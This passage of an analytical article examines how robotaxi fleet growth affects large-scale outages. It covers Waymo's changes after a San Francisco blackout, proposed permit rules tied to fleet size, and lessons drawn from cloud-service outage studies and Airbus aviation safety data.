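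The fleet grew by nearly half between autumn 2025 and November 2026. The worst outage would stay the same size only if the share of cars it stops fell by about a third. Waymo's changes after the blackout may have reduced the share that much for outages caused by dark traffic lights, but they haven't been tested in another blackout of that size.

The record for the largest outage can only stay the same or rise, so a fairer comparison over time uses the worst outage in each year and divides the number of stopped cars by the size of the fleet. City officials would also need the total number of stopped cars, since they have to clear them.

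### Whether larger fleets need stricter rules

Waymo treats the blackout as a case of outdated procedures. It said it was refining its confirmation checks "to match our current scale" and had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

This approach fixes the actual cause. A general limit on fleet size would not have shown engineers that the checks at dark signals were the problem. But Waymo changed the procedure only after it had failed, and other early procedures may also be unsuited to a larger fleet. The training remains useful as the fleet grows, although it prepares city workers to do more of the clearing themselves.

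Koopman and Missy Cummings told Reuters that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure that they can handle large-scale failures, according to Insurance Journal. Koopman wanted proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure.

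Koopman later told Business Insider that with a hundred cars, companies can no longer ignore events that used to be rare enough to overlook. If each car encounters some situation once every ten years, a fleet of 4,488 encounters it more than once a day.

The article does not give the fleet size at which Koopman and Cummings would impose the extra requirements, and a single number would be hard to choose. A company with 1,000 cars in one city is more vulnerable to a blackout than one with 50 cars in each of 20 cities, but a server fault could disable all 1,000 cars at either company. The right threshold also depends on the number of assistants. In the worked example of the San Francisco backlog, long queues appeared when the fleet was a third larger than the staff could support, so a company could pass a test at 1,000 cars and be badly understaffed at 1,400.

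San Francisco asked for emergency plans that scale with the fleet, which avoids setting a single threshold. SFMTA explained that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". The agency was more interested in preparing for larger fleets, larger emergencies or both than in assigning blame for the blackout.

The claim about systemic risk is correct if it refers to the number of cars that can fail together, but it doesn't mean that each car becomes more dangerous. In the crew example, obstruction grew faster than the number of stranded cars when staffing stayed the same, so a company that expands its fleet without adding staff would fall behind.

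The best rule would probably combine the two proposals. Each time a company's fleet in a city grows by, say, a quarter, regulators could require the company to show that its staff could handle a blackout or a lost connection. This would be far less of a burden than a permanent cap on fleet size, and it could reveal a staff shortage before an outage. California's DMV could act on a failed test because it can already limit a company's fleet.

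### What cloud services suggest

Companies that run large websites and online storage also depend on shared servers, and have been growing for longer than robotaxi fleets. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 32 popular internet services from 2009 to 2015. They collected 1,247 news stories and public post-mortems, which described 597 unplanned outages, or about 19 per service. They asked why outages still happened "even with pervasive redundancies", such as spare servers and duplicate data.

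Large, experienced operators still had outages, but these numbers are not enough to tell whether their services became more reliable with age. The study covers outages that journalists or the companies wrote about. An older service usually has more customers, so even a short interruption is more likely to make the news. Older services could have more recorded outages because they failed more often, because they had grown more complex, or because more people noticed.

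Separating these explanations would require each service's total hours of use and a record of minor outages. Robotaxi researchers face the same problem with stalled cars, which attract more attention in a famous city like San Francisco than elsewhere.

CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages of 2016* said cloud outages were becoming rarer and shorter as providers gained experience, but more damaging because more people and businesses depended on the services. One might expect the same pattern in robotaxis. One of the article's examples was an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many websites with separate servers relied on Dyn, so they shared a weakness. But a list of ten large outages cannot establish a trend in frequency, so the article's claim is an informed opinion at best.

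The comparison with robotaxis is closest for server failures but weaker for the recovery. A website failure is over for most users once the site comes back, but after a robotaxi's server comes back, cars may still be blocking each other or have flat batteries, and crews may have to collect them. Cities also can't add spare streets the way a cloud company can add spare servers in another building.

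Robotaxi operators can keep cars in the depot when a storm is coming. This is one advantage they have over cloud providers, because shutting down a cloud service in advance would itself cause an outage.

### What airliners suggest

Commercial aviation shows that total failures can fall while an industry grows. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that the number of accidents has fallen each decade despite the growth in air traffic, so the accident rate must have dropped faster than traffic grew. This is better than the power law predicts for a fleet that grows exponentially.

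Part of the improvement came from new designs. Airbus divides airliners into four generations, the latest of which began with the A320 in 1988. Computers in fourth-generation aircraft prevent the pilot from exceeding safe flight limits. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% below the previous generation's. Fourth-generation aircraft had no such accidents in the decade up to 2025.

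Aviation safety improved unevenly across types of accident. Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, which discusses an edition with data up to 2013, says that crashes into terrain by aircraft under control had fallen dramatically, while runway excursions continued "more or less unabated". Similarly, better robotaxi software might prevent most collisions but leave the number of blocked streets much the same.

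Even in a mature industry, accident counts can vary widely from year to year. Commercial aviation had no fatal accidents and one hull loss (an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) in 2023, then four fatal accidents and 12 hull losses in 2024, according to Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025). If the underlying rate were the same in both years, the chance of all four fatal accidents falling in 2024 would be one in 16. The rise in hull losses is much harder to attribute to chance, but 2023 was an exceptionally good year to compare with.

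Aviation is a poor guide to robotaxi outages, partly because Airbus counts accidents, which correspond to Waymo's crashes rather than its stalled cars. Accident counts leave out aircraft grounded because of a shared defect. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019 after two crashes. The accident statistics include those crashes but not the hundreds of idle aircraft, which are the closer equivalent of a fleet-wide outage.

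An airliner's design also changes slowly. Fourth-generation airliners took more than 35 years to complete 293 million flights, which gives Airbus a large sample for a fairly stable technology. At half a million trips a week, Waymo would match that number in about 11 years, but it would replace its software many times in that period, so evidence about an early version would be of little use in judging the last one.

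The comparison between aircraft generations also has weaknesses. Airbus builds fourth-generation aircraft and benefits from their good record. Older aircraft may also fly for airlines with less money for training and maintenance, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

Air traffic has grown far more slowly than Waymo's mileage, so aviation engineers and regulators have had years to learn from each accident before the number of flights doubled. Waymo's total mileage more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026. To reduce total failures while mileage grows that fast, its engineers would have to improve the cars much faster than the aviation industry improved its aircraft.
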